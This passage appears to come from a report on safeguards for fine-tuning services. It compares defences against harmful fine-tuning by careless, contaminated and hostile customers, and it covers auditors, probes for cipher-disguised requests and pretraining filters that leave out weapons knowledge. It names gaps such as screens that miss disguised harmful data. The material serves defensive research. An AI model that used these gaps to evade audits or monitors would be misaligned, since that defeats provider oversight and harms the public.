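Thinking Machines Lab is expanding. It opened Tinker to everyone in December 2025, with models of up to a trillion parameters (*Tinker*). The company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) argues that few companies customised models because the available tools were poor. This contradicts OpenAI's explanation that companies have less need to customise them. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab each have a commercial interest in their own explanation.

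A hosted model can also become an open one, as Tinker shows. On 5 November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced that a model with 594 billion parameters was available for fine-tuning while its weights were still closed. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. For the earlier Inkling model, Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes tests by four outside organisations, covering general misuse, vulnerable users, dangerous weapons and hacking skills, and loss of control. The company's own tests also paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones in 17 languages to check for excessive refusal, a check that most of the adapter studies lack.

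Once a base model's weights are public, a hostile customer has no reason to fine-tune it through the provider. The provider's safeguards then mainly protect careless customers and those with contaminated data. That is still worthwhile, but an expensive audit of every job would make little sense.

The split between these companies may also change what a typical job looks like. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes monitoring tools for AI systems, who thinks that a few specialised companies are training models more than ever, often with continuous reinforcement learning, while everyone else works with prompts and tools. If so, providers will have fewer but much longer jobs, which favours safeguards whose overhead doesn't grow with the length of the run. The published evidence will also be less applicable, since Ham and colleagues tested only supervised training on small files.

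### Matching safeguards to customers

A provider can't tell in advance whether a customer is careless, has contaminated data or is hostile, so it makes sense to apply the cheap safeguards to every job and reserve the expensive ones, especially human review, for jobs that look suspicious.

SafeInstruct and Buffer-and-Reinforce both add little enough overhead to use on every job. They were about equally safe on entirely harmless files, and SafeInstruct doesn't require the provider to keep an adapter that makes its model harmful. Buffer-and-Reinforce was far safer once the file contained harmful examples. A provider that accepts data from the public should therefore prefer Buffer-and-Reinforce, as long as its own tests show no excessive refusals. One that only fine-tunes for a few known customers could reasonably choose SafeInstruct. The provider can add a repair adapter such as TRACE to models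 that customers trained before these safeguards were in place.

AsFT is hard to justify because it takes more than three hours per job, while Safe LoRA takes less than a minute and gave about the same harmful score with 10% harmful data (26.6% against 26.7%). LDIFS was safer than either on Llama, but it hardly worked on Qwen3-4B.

The evidence that safeguards work is weakest for hostile customers. Hossain and colleagues found no hardening method that withstood their full-strength attacks, so a host has to rely on limiting what customers can do and detecting attacks. Nobody has tested the combinations in the table as a whole, only their separate parts, and two safeguards may fail on the same attack. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the harmful scores come from Ham and colleagues' test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

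| Customer | Combination | Evidence for the parts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | SafeInstruct or Buffer-and-Reinforce, then a test for harmful answers and excessive refusals | After harmless mathematics training, the harmful score was 33.0% with no defence, 7.9% with SafeInstruct and 8.7% with Buffer-and-Reinforce | No test of Buffer-and-Reinforce on general instructions such as Alpaca |
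| Contaminated | Data screen, Buffer-and-Reinforce, a cap on passes and learning rate, then the same test | With 10% harmful data, the harmful score fell from 75.2% to 8.1%. In Peng and colleagues' test on a smaller model, dropping flagged examples from a fully harmful file raised safe answers from 3.3% to 79.2% | The harmful examples were openly harmful, and a screen misses disguised ones |
| Hostile | All of the above, limits on repeated jobs, an audit with human review, a probe and filter on live requests, and withdrawal of the model if needed | Buffer-and-Reinforce scored 8.8% on entirely harmful files. Egler and colleagues' auditor caught 56.2% of hostile jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate. In the cipher benchmark, a probe detected at least 96.8% of disguised requests | No published attack by a customer who knows the defences, and no test of the combination |
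| Hostile and seeking weapons knowledge | The same, with a base model whose pretraining data left that knowledge out | O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of training on biological threats | Only possible for a provider that pretrains its own model, and no protection against other kinds of harm |
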